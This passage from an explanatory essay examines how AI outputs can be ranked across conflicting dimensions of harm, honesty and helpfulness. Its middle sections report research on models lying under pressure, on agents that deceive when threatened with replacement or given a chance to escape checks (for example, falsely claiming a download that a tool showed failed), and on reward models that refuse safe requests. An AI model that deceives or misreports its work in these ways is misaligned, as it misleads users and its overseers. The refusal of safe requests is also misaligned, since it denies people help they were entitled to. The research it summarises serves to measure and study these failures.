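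Each percentage is the share of admissible weights that support a ranking, not a measure of how much more harmful one output is. A is more harmful than A+ at every weight, so that ranking has 100% support, but the gap between their scores is never more than 0.7. A is more harmful than B at only 67% of the weights, but the gap reaches 1.6 when danger has a weight of 0.7.

The percentage also depends on which quantity is spread evenly. An evaluator could describe the same range of weights as an exchange rate, where one point of danger counts for between 0.67 and 2.33 points of demeaning content. A is more harmful than B when the rate is above 1. Spreading the rates evenly instead of the weights raises the support from 67% to 80%, with the same ratings and the same range. So the figure means little unless the evaluator can justify the choice of what to spread evenly.

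### What Arrow's theorem rules out

So far the example has assumed weighted sums, which need evenly spaced ratings and a way to compare a point of danger with a point of insult. Perhaps raters can only put outputs in order on each dimension. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rules for combining several people's preference orders into one social order cannot meet a short list of plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to dimensions, treating each one as a voter. For harm, the conditions are:

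- **Order only:** the rule uses the order of the outputs on each dimension and nothing else. Stretching a scale without changing its order makes no difference.
- **Complete and transitive result:** the rule ranks or ties every pair, and does so consistently.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of ratings.
- **Weak Pareto:** an output that is higher on every dimension is more harmful overall.
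- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of two outputs depends only on their own ratings, not on those of a third.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no dimension decides every pair on which it shows a difference.

If there are at least three outputs and a finite number of dimensions, no rule meets all six conditions.

The proof is short for two dimensions. Suppose A is more dangerous than B but less demeaning, and the rule ranks A as more harmful. Because the rule uses only order and ignores other outputs, it must rank A above B whatever their scores are, as long as A is higher on danger and B is higher on demeaning content. Now add an output D that is lower than B on both dimensions. B is more harmful than D by weak Pareto, so A is more harmful than D by transitivity. A is also more dangerous than D, but D could be more or less demeaning than A, so danger alone determines the ranking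 of this pair. Repeating the step with other outputs extends the result to every pair, which makes danger a dictator. If the rule ranks B as more harmful than A, the same argument makes demeaning content the dictator.

The rule cannot declare a tie between A and B. Suppose it did. A worse version of A with ratings (7, 2) is higher than A on both dimensions, so it would be more harmful than A and therefore more harmful than B. It is also more dangerous and less demeaning than B, so by the first part of the proof danger would decide every pair, including A and B, which contradicts the tie. This step is the small-improvement argument in reverse, with a slightly worse version of A instead of a better one.

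One response is to accept that overall harm makes no sense and compare outputs only on danger or only on demeaning content. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most words with several dimensions, because people use them successfully without picking out one dimension, so they look for a condition to give up instead.

Weak Pareto seems almost indisputable to them. Giving up non-dictatorship means letting one dimension take absolute priority, as the score 11 × danger + demeaning content does. Without independence, changing a third output could reverse the ranking of A and B. Restricting the domain is more appealing, because some combinations of ratings may never occur, but similar impossibility results hold for many restricted domains.

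Someone who gives up transitivity could use majority rule, which compares the number of dimensions on which each output is at least as high as the other. It ties both A and A+ with B, because in each pair each output is higher on one dimension, yet it ranks A above A+. With three dimensions, it can rank x as more harmful than y, y as more harmful than z, and z as more harmful than x. Most philosophers consider such a cycle a reason to reject the rule.

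Giving up completeness instead allows ranking by dominance. John Weymark proved in 1984 that dominance is the only rule that satisfies certain conditions, including transitivity, equal treatment of all dimensions, and Strong Pareto, the principle that an output is more harmful than any output it dominates. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the corresponding principle for value against recent counterexamples. But equal treatment is hard to justify for harm. In an election it is a matter of fairness to voters, whereas danger may matter more than insult. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also suspect that dominance leaves far too many pairs unranked, as it does with the lethal dose and the condescending phrase.

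The other solution they find attractive is to drop the order-only condition. If the ratings are evenly spaced and their units can be compared across dimensions, weighted sums satisfy the other five conditions. But these conditions do not fix the weights, so many rules remain admissible and the comparative is vague.

The form of the rule may be uncertain too. If each scale has a true zero but the units cannot be compared, one well-known set of conditions allows only weighted products, which multiply the ratings after raising each to a power. With equal weights, B is then more harmful than A (3.16 against 2.45), whereas the two tie under the weighted sum. A becomes more harmful only when the weight on danger is above about 0.59, so its support over the range from 0.4 to 0.7 falls from 67% to 35%. Products are a poor choice for harm in any case. The lethal dose is rated 10 for danger and 0 for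 demeaning content, so its product is 0, the same as for a completely harmless answer.

### Dimensions with different kinds of scale

The two dimensions may not allow the same kind of measurement. An evaluator could measure danger by the expected number of hospital admissions, where zero means none and four is twice as many as two, but may only be able to rank demeaning content from mildest to worst. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, ask how to combine such scales and find almost nothing on the question in the literature except an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya.

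Her theorem concerns dimensions that fall into two or more groups, each with its own kind of scale and with no comparisons between groups. The ranking must be complete and transitive, work for all possible ratings and depend only on those ratings. An output that is higher on every dimension must rank higher overall, and a tiny change in ratings must not overturn a strict ranking. The ranking must also stay the same if someone re-expresses a group's ratings in a way that its scale allows, such as changing the unit. Under these conditions, one group alone determines the ranking, and the others do not even break ties. For the painkiller answers, either danger or demeaning content would have no effect on which answer ranks as more harmful.

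To put both dimensions on the same kind of scale, an evaluator would have to either reduce hospital admissions to an order, which discards useful information, or turn the order for demeaning content into numbers, which is arbitrary. Suppose each output gets one point for every output that is less demeaning than it. C then gets 3, B gets 2, and A and A+ get 0. If someone adds an output that is more demeaning than A but less demeaning than B, B's score rises to 3, and the gap between A and B grows although neither output has changed.

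Giving up completeness also avoids the theorem, and dominance works with mixed scales because it uses only order. Hedden and Nebel don't favor giving up completeness, because they believe comparatives are complete. They also doubt that the scales can be made comparable, because it seems nonsensical to ask whether a country's elections are freer than its civil liberties are secure. They prefer to reject the requirement that a ranking must stay the same under every permitted re-expression of the scales.

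Nebel's related work, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden outline, explains why that might be reasonable. The number 70 alone does not show whether someone's mass has changed or only the unit, but 70 kilograms does. A rule that works with quantities instead of bare numbers can treat a real change in danger differently from a change of unit. This makes more rules possible but does not determine which one to use. For evaluators, the more modest lesson is that rating both danger and insult from 0 to 10 is no evidence that the ratings measure them on the same kind of scale.

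### The case for comparability

The vague reading and the incomplete reading both leave A and B without a definite ranking, but only the incomplete reading makes them incomparable. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue that no two things are incomparable in the ordinary sense of a comparative. They call their principle Comparability: for any gradable word F, if two things can both be assessed for F at all, at least one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes cases such as the square root of two, which has no height to compare.

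Their first argument is that everyday reasoning relies on the principle. The following inferences all sound valid:

- A isn't as harmful as B. So B is more harmful than A.
- A is no more harmful than B. So B is at least as harmful as A.
- A is no less harmful than B. So A is at least as harmful as B.

If A and B were incomparable, each inference would have a true premise and a false conclusion. Dorr and colleagues think the truth of Comparability best explains why such inferences seem valid.

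A defender of incomparability could reply that the premises presuppose that A and B are comparable, just as "Sue has stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke. Presuppositions normally remain when a sentence is put inside an "if" clause, so Dorr and colleagues use such clauses to test the reply. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate. Someone can still say that even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−. Nobody would object that the speaker has assumed the papers are comparable. People also don't generally supply missing assumptions of this kind without noticing. For example, no one infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

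The inferences are less convincing in other wordings. For example, "It is not the case that A is as harmful as B, so B is more harmful" does not sound obviously valid. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people can use "it is not the case that" to refuse to assert something rather than to deny it. A rater who will not say that A is as harmful as B may likewise be refusing to assert the claim without denying it.

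Dorr and colleagues also make an exception for combined adjectives. Neither A nor B is "at least as dangerous and demeaning" as the other, but they do not count this phrase as a genuine comparative because it combines two comparisons. Dominance for the painkiller answers is the same double comparison. Their argument therefore gives evaluators a reason not to treat dominance as the meaning of "more harmful than", but no reason to stop using it.

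### Strong Monotonicity

Dorr and colleagues' second argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, according to which, if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. Flanigan and Halstead used a similar idea to defend comparability, but they assumed that vague words have exact boundaries. Dorr and colleagues do not need that assumption.

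It follows that two incomparable outputs must either both be harmful or both not be. Otherwise the harmful one would be more harmful, and they would be comparable. The trouble starts when incomparable pairs form a chain. Suppose only dominance ranks outputs, and take these four:

C (7, 6) → (8, 1) → (0, 2) → (1, 0)

Neither output in each neighbouring pair dominates the other. If C is harmful, then (8, 1) must be harmful, so (0, 2) must be, and so must (1, 0), an answer with a trace of danger and no insult at all. Narrowing the weights on danger to the range from 0.4 to 0.7 does not solve the problem if unranked pairs still count as incomparable. A longer chain, with seven steps instead of three, connects the same two outputs:

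C (7, 6) → (10, 3) → (0, 10) → (5, 0) → (0, 4) → (2, 0) → (0, 2) → (1, 0)

A believer in incomparability could say that the chain breaks at the boundary of "harmful", so that every harmful output is comparable with every output that is not harmful. Dorr and colleagues call such a break a bottleneck and find it arbitrary, because danger and insult conflict in the same way on both sides of the boundary. The principle also seems to hold for "very harmful" and "extremely harmful", each of which would need its own bottleneck. Since people can draw the line for "very" almost anywhere, the bottlenecks could multiply until no incomparable pairs remain.

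The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Gustafsson rejects it for "good" because, combined with other claims about value, it conflicts with incomparability. Dorr and colleagues reply that he and others who reject it must explain why the inference about Kara and Sam seems so plainly valid. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that some things may be incomparable in value.

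The vague reading does not have this problem. For any fixed weight and cut-off, an output above the cut-off scores higher than one that is not, so Strong Monotonicity holds. It can still seem to fail if someone confuses "not definitely harmful" with "not harmful", as in the earlier case of B and the borderline A+. Dorr and colleagues think that apparent incomparability is really vagueness. They also assume that even a vague statement is either true or not true, which some theories of vagueness deny.

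Their arguments give evaluators good reason to hesitate before calling A and B incomparable, but do not help rank the pair, because Comparability implies only that some relation holds, not which one.

### What a pass/fail label implies

Strong Monotonicity matters most for pass/fail labels. Suppose a developer counts an output as harmful if it has a rating of 6 or more on any dimension. A fails because its danger rating is 6, while B passes because its ratings are 2 and 5. If the labels mean "harmful" and "not harmful", Strong Monotonicity implies that A is more harmful than B. Dominance does not support that ranking, and the developer may not have intended it.

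Small changes to the rule remove or reverse the ranking. With a cut-off of 5 on both dimensions, A and B both fail. With a cut-off of 7 for danger and 5 for demeaning content, B fails and A passes. So a rule without weights can still favour one dimension over another through its cut-offs.

According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that cut-offs work in several ways for ordinary words. Someone is healthy if they reach the standard on every dimension of health, but sick if they reach the standard for sickness on any one dimension. "Intelligent" may require reaching the standard on a certain number of dimensions. The developer's rule treats "harmful" like "sick", since reaching the standard for harm on any one dimension is enough.

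Such rules can produce sensible labels, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to Sassoon's tentative suggestion that the same patterns apply to comparatives. If being at least as high on any one dimension made an output at least as harmful, A+ and A would each be at least as harmful as the other, because they are equally demeaning. They would therefore be equally harmful, even though A is more dangerous. Counting how many cut-offs each output meets has a similar problem. With a cut-off of 5 on both dimensions, C and an output rated (6, 5) would each meet two cut-offs, so they would tie even though C is higher on both dimensions.

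A developer who wants to block A and allow B can avoid the unintended ranking by changing what the label means. The label could be "fails the danger limit", which applies only to danger, where A is worse. It could also be "blocked under the policy", which records a decision without implying that a blocked output is more harmful than an allowed one. There may be good reasons for a strict limit on danger alone, especially if injuries are irreversible.

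### The three approaches compared

The single score and the graded predicate in the table both use weighted sums. For the graded predicate, the weight on danger ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and a score above 2.5 counts as harmful.

| Approach | Verdict on A against B | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | A tie at a weight of 0.5, but A is more harmful at 0.6 | Evenly spaced ratings and one exact weight | The choice of weight creates a ranking or a tie that nobody can defend |
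| Partial order | Unranked, both by dominance and with weights from 0.4 to 0.7 | Ratings on agreed dimensions, plus a range of weights if dominance ranks too few pairs | Too many pairs stay unranked, or a missing dimension counts for nothing |
| Graded predicate | Both are harmful, but neither is definitely more harmful; A is more harmful on 67% of the weights | Ratings, a set of admissible rules and a cut-off | Readers take the 67% for an amount of harm, or infer rankings from the labels |

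The partial order and the graded predicate can use the same ratings and weights, and here they give the same definite rankings. If Dorr and colleagues are right, an evaluator who uses a partial order should call A and B unranked instead of incomparable, but does not need to change any rankings.

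## Why are honesty and helpfulness hard to rank?

An expert who reads answers A and B can see the danger in one and the insult in the other, but honesty is harder to see. Answer A leaves out a warning about a drug interaction. This is an honest mistake if the model had no information about the interaction, but if it did, the model withheld what the user asked about. The answer's wording is the same in both cases. *JUST ASK JEV* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls failures of this kind relational, because an evaluator has to compare the response with something outside it, such as the model's own belief.

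### Honesty and accuracy

A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, even if it doesn't match the facts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead, so a model can look more honest just because it knows more. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone else accept it as true. Because people disagree about whether language models have beliefs, they use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise.

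The benchmark has 1,500 test cases, each about a proposition whose truth is known. Suppose the proposition is that a company's medicine interacts with a common painkiller. A test would go like this:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write a press statement for the company.
2. Neutral prompts put the factual question to the model three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, two more prompts approach it indirectly.
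3. An AI judge works out what each reply claims about the proposition, if anything.
4. A program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

When the model believes the interaction exists, its press statement is honest if it admits the interaction, a lie if it denies it, and evasive if it only tells patients to consult their doctor. If the model's neutral answers contradict each other, it has no belief about the interaction and so cannot have lied about it. MASK puts these cases in the same class as evasions and refusals. If the model wrongly believes there is no interaction and its statement denies one, the statement is honest but inaccurate.

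Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, the amount of training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Those models date from early 2025 or before. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a later evaluation of models for use by the Dutch government, reports a weak positive trend between factuality and honesty overall, but it gives GPT-5 both the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14) of any model it tested.

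### Lying least and being honest most often

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of cases in which the model lies, so an evasive answer counts for as much as an honest one. Three invented models show why that matters:

| Model | Honest | Lying | Evasive | Honesty score | Honest share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
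| 3 | 40% | 15% | 45% | 85% | 72.7% |

Model 1 is honest most often. Model 2 lies least and gets the best honesty score, mostly by not giving definite answers. Model 3 is the most reliable when it gives a definite answer. No model dominates another on the rates of honesty and lying, because every model that lies less than another is also honest less often.

An evaluator could rank the three models with the formula honest − k × lying, where k is the number of honest answers needed to make up for one lie. Model 1 comes first if k is below 2/3, Model 3 if k is between 2/3 and 6, and Model 2 if k is above 6. The result depends on a weight, as it did for danger and insult.

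The same split occurs in MASK's results. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of lying (13.1%) but was honest in only 13.9% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied twice as often (26.6%) but had the highest rate of honesty (47.6%). The formula above ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet higher unless one lie outweighs about 2.5 honest answers. Llama's low rate of lying probably owes a lot to ignorance, which is not what people usually mean by honesty. It showed an accurate belief in only 23% of cases, and a model without a consistent belief cannot lie.

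Even which model lies least can depend on how lies are counted. Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once. Llama 3.1 8B lied less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a single run (23.5% against 26.6%) but more over ten runs (46.7% against 42.1%). A developer who cares about the typical answer and one who cares about the worst answer would rank these two models in opposite order.

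### Lies, omissions and misleading truths

MASK tests only for explicit falsehoods. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting an output as deceptive if it systematically produces or maintains false beliefs in the people who receive it. An invented citation is deceptive under this definition even if the model had no aim in inventing it, but it would not count as a lie under MASK. So the two definitions can give different answers about whether an output is dishonest at all, not just how dishonest it is.

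One taxonomy sorts deception by its mechanism, its object (what the output misrepresents) and how far it serves a goal. The three mechanisms are fabrication, which produces false content; omission, which leaves out relevant truths; and pragmatic distortion, which misleads with technically true statements.

To see whether these fall on one scale, suppose a model has good evidence that the user's two medicines interact, but the evidence does not show how serious the interaction is at normal doses. Compare four replies:

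| Reply | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| Plain lie | The two medicines do not interact |
| Misleading truth | Millions of people take both every year |
| Omission | The correct dose of the painkiller, and nothing about the interaction |
| False confidence | They interact, but this is certainly harmless at normal doses |

Shi and colleagues class false confidence as a form of fabrication, so it is not a fourth mechanism. The difference is that the reply misrepresents how sure the model is. The four replies therefore differ in more than one respect, and it is not obvious how much each should count.

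Some of the pairs are fairly easy to rank. The plain lie departs further from the model's belief than the omission and misleads the user at least as badly, so most people would call it more dishonest. The misleading truth and the false confidence are harder to compare. The misleading truth contains no false sentence, but a user may well conclude from it that there is no interaction. The reply with false confidence makes a claim the evidence does not support, but the user learns that an interaction exists.

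Ease of detection complicates even the comparison between the plain lie and the misleading truth. A user who looks up the lie will find that it is false, but simple fact-checking won't show that a true sentence is misleading. Shi and colleagues think this may make pragmatic distortion particularly dangerous. It is less clear whether being harder to detect also makes a reply more *dishonest*, rather than just more harmful.

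Ranking the mechanisms instead of the replies would not help, because each mechanism includes both trivial and serious cases. A lie about liking the user's poem is surely less dishonest than hiding a fatal side effect. Judging an omission also requires a standard for what the speaker should have said, because no answer can include every relevant truth. The standard is clear for answer A, since the user asked whether the medicines were safe together.

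Goals are harder still to judge from the output. Shi and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned in training to agree with users, or it may be pursuing an aim such as keeping the user engaged. Many people would call the last case the most dishonest, although the sentence is the same in all three. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) includes part of this distinction in its scoring rubric, which counts a deliberately misleading selection of truths as deception, but not an ordinary error or a falsehood that the response labels as false.

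Most tests do not measure these differences. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test fabrication, 18% test omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. A model that never states a falsehood but often gives answers like A could therefore score very well on most of them.

### When inducements reverse the order of models

A model's honesty can also vary with its circumstances. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,532 pairs of tasks for AI agents, models that use tools and carry out several steps. The tasks cover 28 professional scenarios and belong to three families: using tools and reporting the results, writing code that has to pass tests, and working through a long process while giving updates.

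Each pair has a neutral version and an induced version with the same facts, files and tools. The induced version adds one of four conditions: pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. The agent's materials contain the relevant facts, so the evaluator does not need to elicit a belief. For example, if a tool's output shows that a file does not exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, the agent has misrepresented that output. Claude Fable 5 judged whether each run was deceptive and agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

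All nine models deceived more often under inducement in all three families, by 42 percentage points on average. The average induced rate was 87% for long tasks, 51% for tool use and 37% for coding. The long tasks also changed the order of the models most:

| Model, long tasks | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 1.50% | 47.81% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.09% | 99.64% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 5.50% | 84.70% |
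| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21.72% | 99.45% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 33.10% | 94.00% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.50% | 98.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.12% | 78.59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.70% | 97.10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.29% | 83.33% |

When conditions change from neutral to inducement, Grok 4.5 goes from the second-lowest deception rate to the highest, while Claude Opus 5 goes from the highest to the third-lowest. The nine models form 36 pairs, and 20 of these reverse order between the two conditions. GPT 5.6-Sol has the lowest rate in both, so it can be ranked against every other model here. In coding, it cannot be ranked against DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it deceives less under neutral conditions (1.60% against 4.27%) but more under inducement (31.70% against 21.86%).

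Eight pairs reverse in coding and ten in tool use. A few of these reversals depend on differences of less than one percentage point and may well be noise. In tool use, for example, GPT 5.6-Sol has 36.80% and Claude Opus 5 has 36.04%. Grok's extreme result is specific to long tasks. Averaged over the three families, DeepSeek V4-Flash has the highest induced rate, at 73% against 65% for Grok.

Adding inducements can make a model deceive less. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with an incentive and then added the other three conditions one at a time, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the added inducements made the manipulation obvious. They tested only one model and one order of conditions, but the result is a good reason not to treat "induced" as a single level of difficulty.

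The reversals show that Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 deceive in different circumstances, so neither model dominates the other when each condition counts as a dimension. They do not show that any two outputs are incomparable in honesty. DecepEval labels each run as deceptive or not and never compares two runs, so the same reversals could appear even if every pair of runs had a clear ranking.

The models may still be easy to rank for a particular use. If a share q of a company's long tasks resemble the induced ones, the expected deception rate is 3.09 + 96.55q percent for Grok and 58.29 + 25.04q percent for Claude Opus 5. Grok deceives less often if q is below about 77%. A company that knows q can rank the two models by how often they deceive, without weighing one kind of dishonesty against another.

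It may not know q, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. The correlation was −0.16 and not statistically significant. A sample of 12 models is weak evidence, and a player who deceives because the game requires it is not really being dishonest.

### Which false answer is closer to the truth?

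A true answer is more accurate than a false one, but evaluators also need to compare false answers with each other. If the safe limit for a painkiller is eight tablets a day, an answer that gives nine is wrong, but it is much closer to the truth than one that gives 900.

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a general account of such comparisons because he thought science progresses through a series of false theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), he divided everything that follows logically from a theory into true and false consequences. He counted one theory as closer to the truth than another if it has all the other's true consequences and more, without any additional false ones, or if it has fewer false consequences and loses no true ones. This is also a dominance comparison, with true and false consequences as the two dimensions.

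In 1974, David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two halves. Let X and Y be false theories, and let f be a false consequence of X.

- **More truth brings more falsehood.** Suppose X has a true consequence t that Y lacks. Then "t and f" follows from X, and it is false because f is false. It cannot follow from Y, because t would then follow from Y too. So X has a false consequence that Y lacks.
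- **Less falsehood brings less truth.** Suppose Y has a false consequence g that X lacks. The statement "if f then g" is true, because in logic such a statement is false only when f is true and g is false. It follows from Y, because g does. It cannot follow from X, because f and "if f then g" together would give g. So Y has a true consequence that X lacks.

For the tablets, let X be "the limit is nine" and Y be "the limit is 900". X implies that the limit is below 100, which is true, and Y does not. But X also implies "the limit is below 100 and it is nine", which is false and does not follow from Y. X, the better answer, therefore gains a falsehood along with every truth, so Popper's definition leaves the pair unranked.

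The definition fails because it allows any logical consequence to block a ranking, including artificial ones like "t and f". This failure doesn't show that nine and 900 are equally inaccurate, or incomparable.

Popper's definition also implies that no false answer is as close to the truth as an empty one, such as "either the limit is eight tablets or it is not". MASK's score similarly gives full credit for evasion, although it is meant to measure honesty, not accuracy.

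Later accounts restore some rankings by comparing only some of each theory's consequences. Comparing only the true ones makes "nine tablets, and they cure cancer" closer to the truth than "nine tablets", because adding a false claim always adds some true consequences. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner instead count only relevant consequences, which are basic statements, their negations, and "or" combinations of these. This ranks many false theories, but it never ranks a false theory above a true one, however uninformative the true one is. They later fixed that by giving the consequences numerical weights.

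Risto Hilpinen proposed comparing answers by how closely the nearest and furthest possibilities they allow resemble the real situation. If the correct number of tablets is eight, "nine or ten tablets" allows errors of one and two, while "20 to 30 tablets" allows errors from 12 to 22, so the first answer is closer on both counts. But "nine to 50" and "exactly 15" remain unranked, because the range allows a smaller error (one tablet against seven) but also a much larger one (42 against seven). Hilpinen's account is therefore a partial order, though a considerably more useful one than Popper's. Like Popper's, it never ranks a false answer above a true one.

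A single number can rank or tie every pair, but the evaluator has to choose the formula. Two candidates are the average error over all the possibilities an answer allows, and the sum of those errors:

| Answer (the truth is 8) | Possible errors | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 tablets | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Exactly 12 tablets | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 tablets | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 6 |

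"9 to 11" is closer to the truth than "exactly 12" by the average, but further away by the sum. The sum penalises vagueness so heavily that it even ranks "exactly 12" above the true answer "6 to 10". The average also behaves oddly, since it gives "8 or 20" an error of 6 and the less informative "7, 8, 9 or 20" an error of only 3.5, although both are true.

The ranking may also depend on which facts the evaluator treats as basic. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. But the evaluator could instead ask whether it is hot, whether heat and rain are both present or both absent, and whether the same holds for heat and wind. The true answers are all yes. The first forecast implies no to all three, so it makes three mistakes. The second implies no, yes and yes, so it makes only one. Logic alone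 does not favour either set of questions, though most people would say that asking about heat, rain and wind separately is more natural.

Combining the approaches does not remove the need to choose between them. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proves that adding the demands of either Popper-style approach to a strong version of the likeness approach makes the notion of closeness to the truth trivial again. Keeping only the demands about content avoids this problem, but those demands do not settle which answers are closer to the truth. The choice hardly matters for a question with a numerical answer, such as how many tablets to take, because everyone can agree to measure the error in tablets, but it matters much more for a paragraph of medical advice with a dozen claims, some of them wrong.

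### Helpful to whom?

Helpfulness has dimensions too, and it depends on what the user wants. Suppose two correct answers to the painkiller question differ in length. The short one says not to combine the medicines and names a safer painkiller. The long one explains how the interaction works and gives the evidence. A patient with a headache rates the short answer 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and the long one 5, while a pharmacy student rates them 3 and 8.

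Each user can easily rank the two answers, but neither answer is more helpful in general, because neither helps both users more. To say which is more helpful, we have to say for whom, just as Chang thinks comparisons need a covering consideration. This is again a partial order, with users in place of dimensions, and Arrow's theorem applies in its original form.

A developer could average helpfulness over users. If a share p of them are patients and the rest are students, the short answer averages 3 + 6p and the long one 8 − 3p, so the short answer scores higher when more than about 56% of users are patients. But this assumes a point of helpfulness means the same for both kinds of user. And if the model can tell which kind of user is asking, the developer doesn't need a general ranking.

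Even when we know who the user is, that one user may be unable to rank two answers because their goals conflict. A student who wants to finish an essay tonight and also learn the subject may find that one answer is better for finishing the essay and the other is better for learning.

Some evidence suggests that users differ in which models they prefer. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to their own prompts. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 active users. The correlation between these rankings and the overall one averaged 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess, but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

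Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single ranking is a poor guide for most users. That may be right, but the figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The 20 models form 190 pairs, but the average user had about 59 prompts, and some had cast only 25 votes. Rankings based on so few votes would differ by chance even if everyone had the same taste. The two methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the statistics account for part of the disagreement. And because users wrote their own prompts, some of the differences may reflect what they asked rather than what they valued in an answer.

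*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) controls for the task more closely by rewriting the same benchmark problems for different types of user. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it was compared with for beginners and intermediate users, but its win rate rose sharply on the personalised versions. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, also found contradictory preferences in a dataset of more than 10,000 subjective queries.

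### One score for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often train a single reward model to score both helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the effects of this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They used Anthropic's public comparisons, which come in separate sets for the two criteria, to train some reward models on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. They trained 54 reward models in total, using six small base models and three random seeds.

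The test tasks ask a reward model to give its highest score to the response marked as correct. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tasks | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| 8 harmlessness tasks | 31% | 71% | 61% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Answering safe requests that sound dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

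The mixed models scored about one point lower than the specialists on helpfulness and about ten points lower on harmlessness. The harmlessness average needs careful reading because most of its eight tasks reward refusal, and the harmless-only models favoured refusal almost everywhere, including where it was wrong. On the two harmlessness tasks in the last two rows, the mixed models averaged slightly higher, at 53% against 51%.

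Tanwar and Atanasova also measured "retention", which is the mixed model's accuracy on the items that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, which they consider low. However, retention is a harsh measure when the specialists have opposite habits. If one always picks the refusal and the other always picks the answer, one of them is right on every item that pairs a refusal with an answer, whatever the request is. A mixed model can get some of these items wrong without having lost any real ability.

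They also found more direct evidence inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for each criterion were shared between the helpful and harmless specialists, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the unshared ones lowered scores by at most slightly more than one point.

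They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed models and measured whether the two specialists pushed the results in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). The average was −0.5 for harmlessness tasks but only −0.04 for helpfulness tasks, so the evidence of a conflict is much weaker for helpfulness. The base models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones might separate the two criteria better.

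None of this shows that helpfulness and harmlessness are incomparable, since every test item has a response marked as correct. A different problem is that each training comparison comes from a set about either helpfulness or harmlessness, so the labels don't record how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The reward model trained on both sets still gives every output a single number, and how it trades one criterion against the other depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind happened to be in the data.

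## What do human and AI judges do with pairs they cannot rank?

A judge who cannot rank two outputs usually still has to record a verdict, such as a winner, a draw or two equal scores. The verdict alone does not show why the judge chose it.

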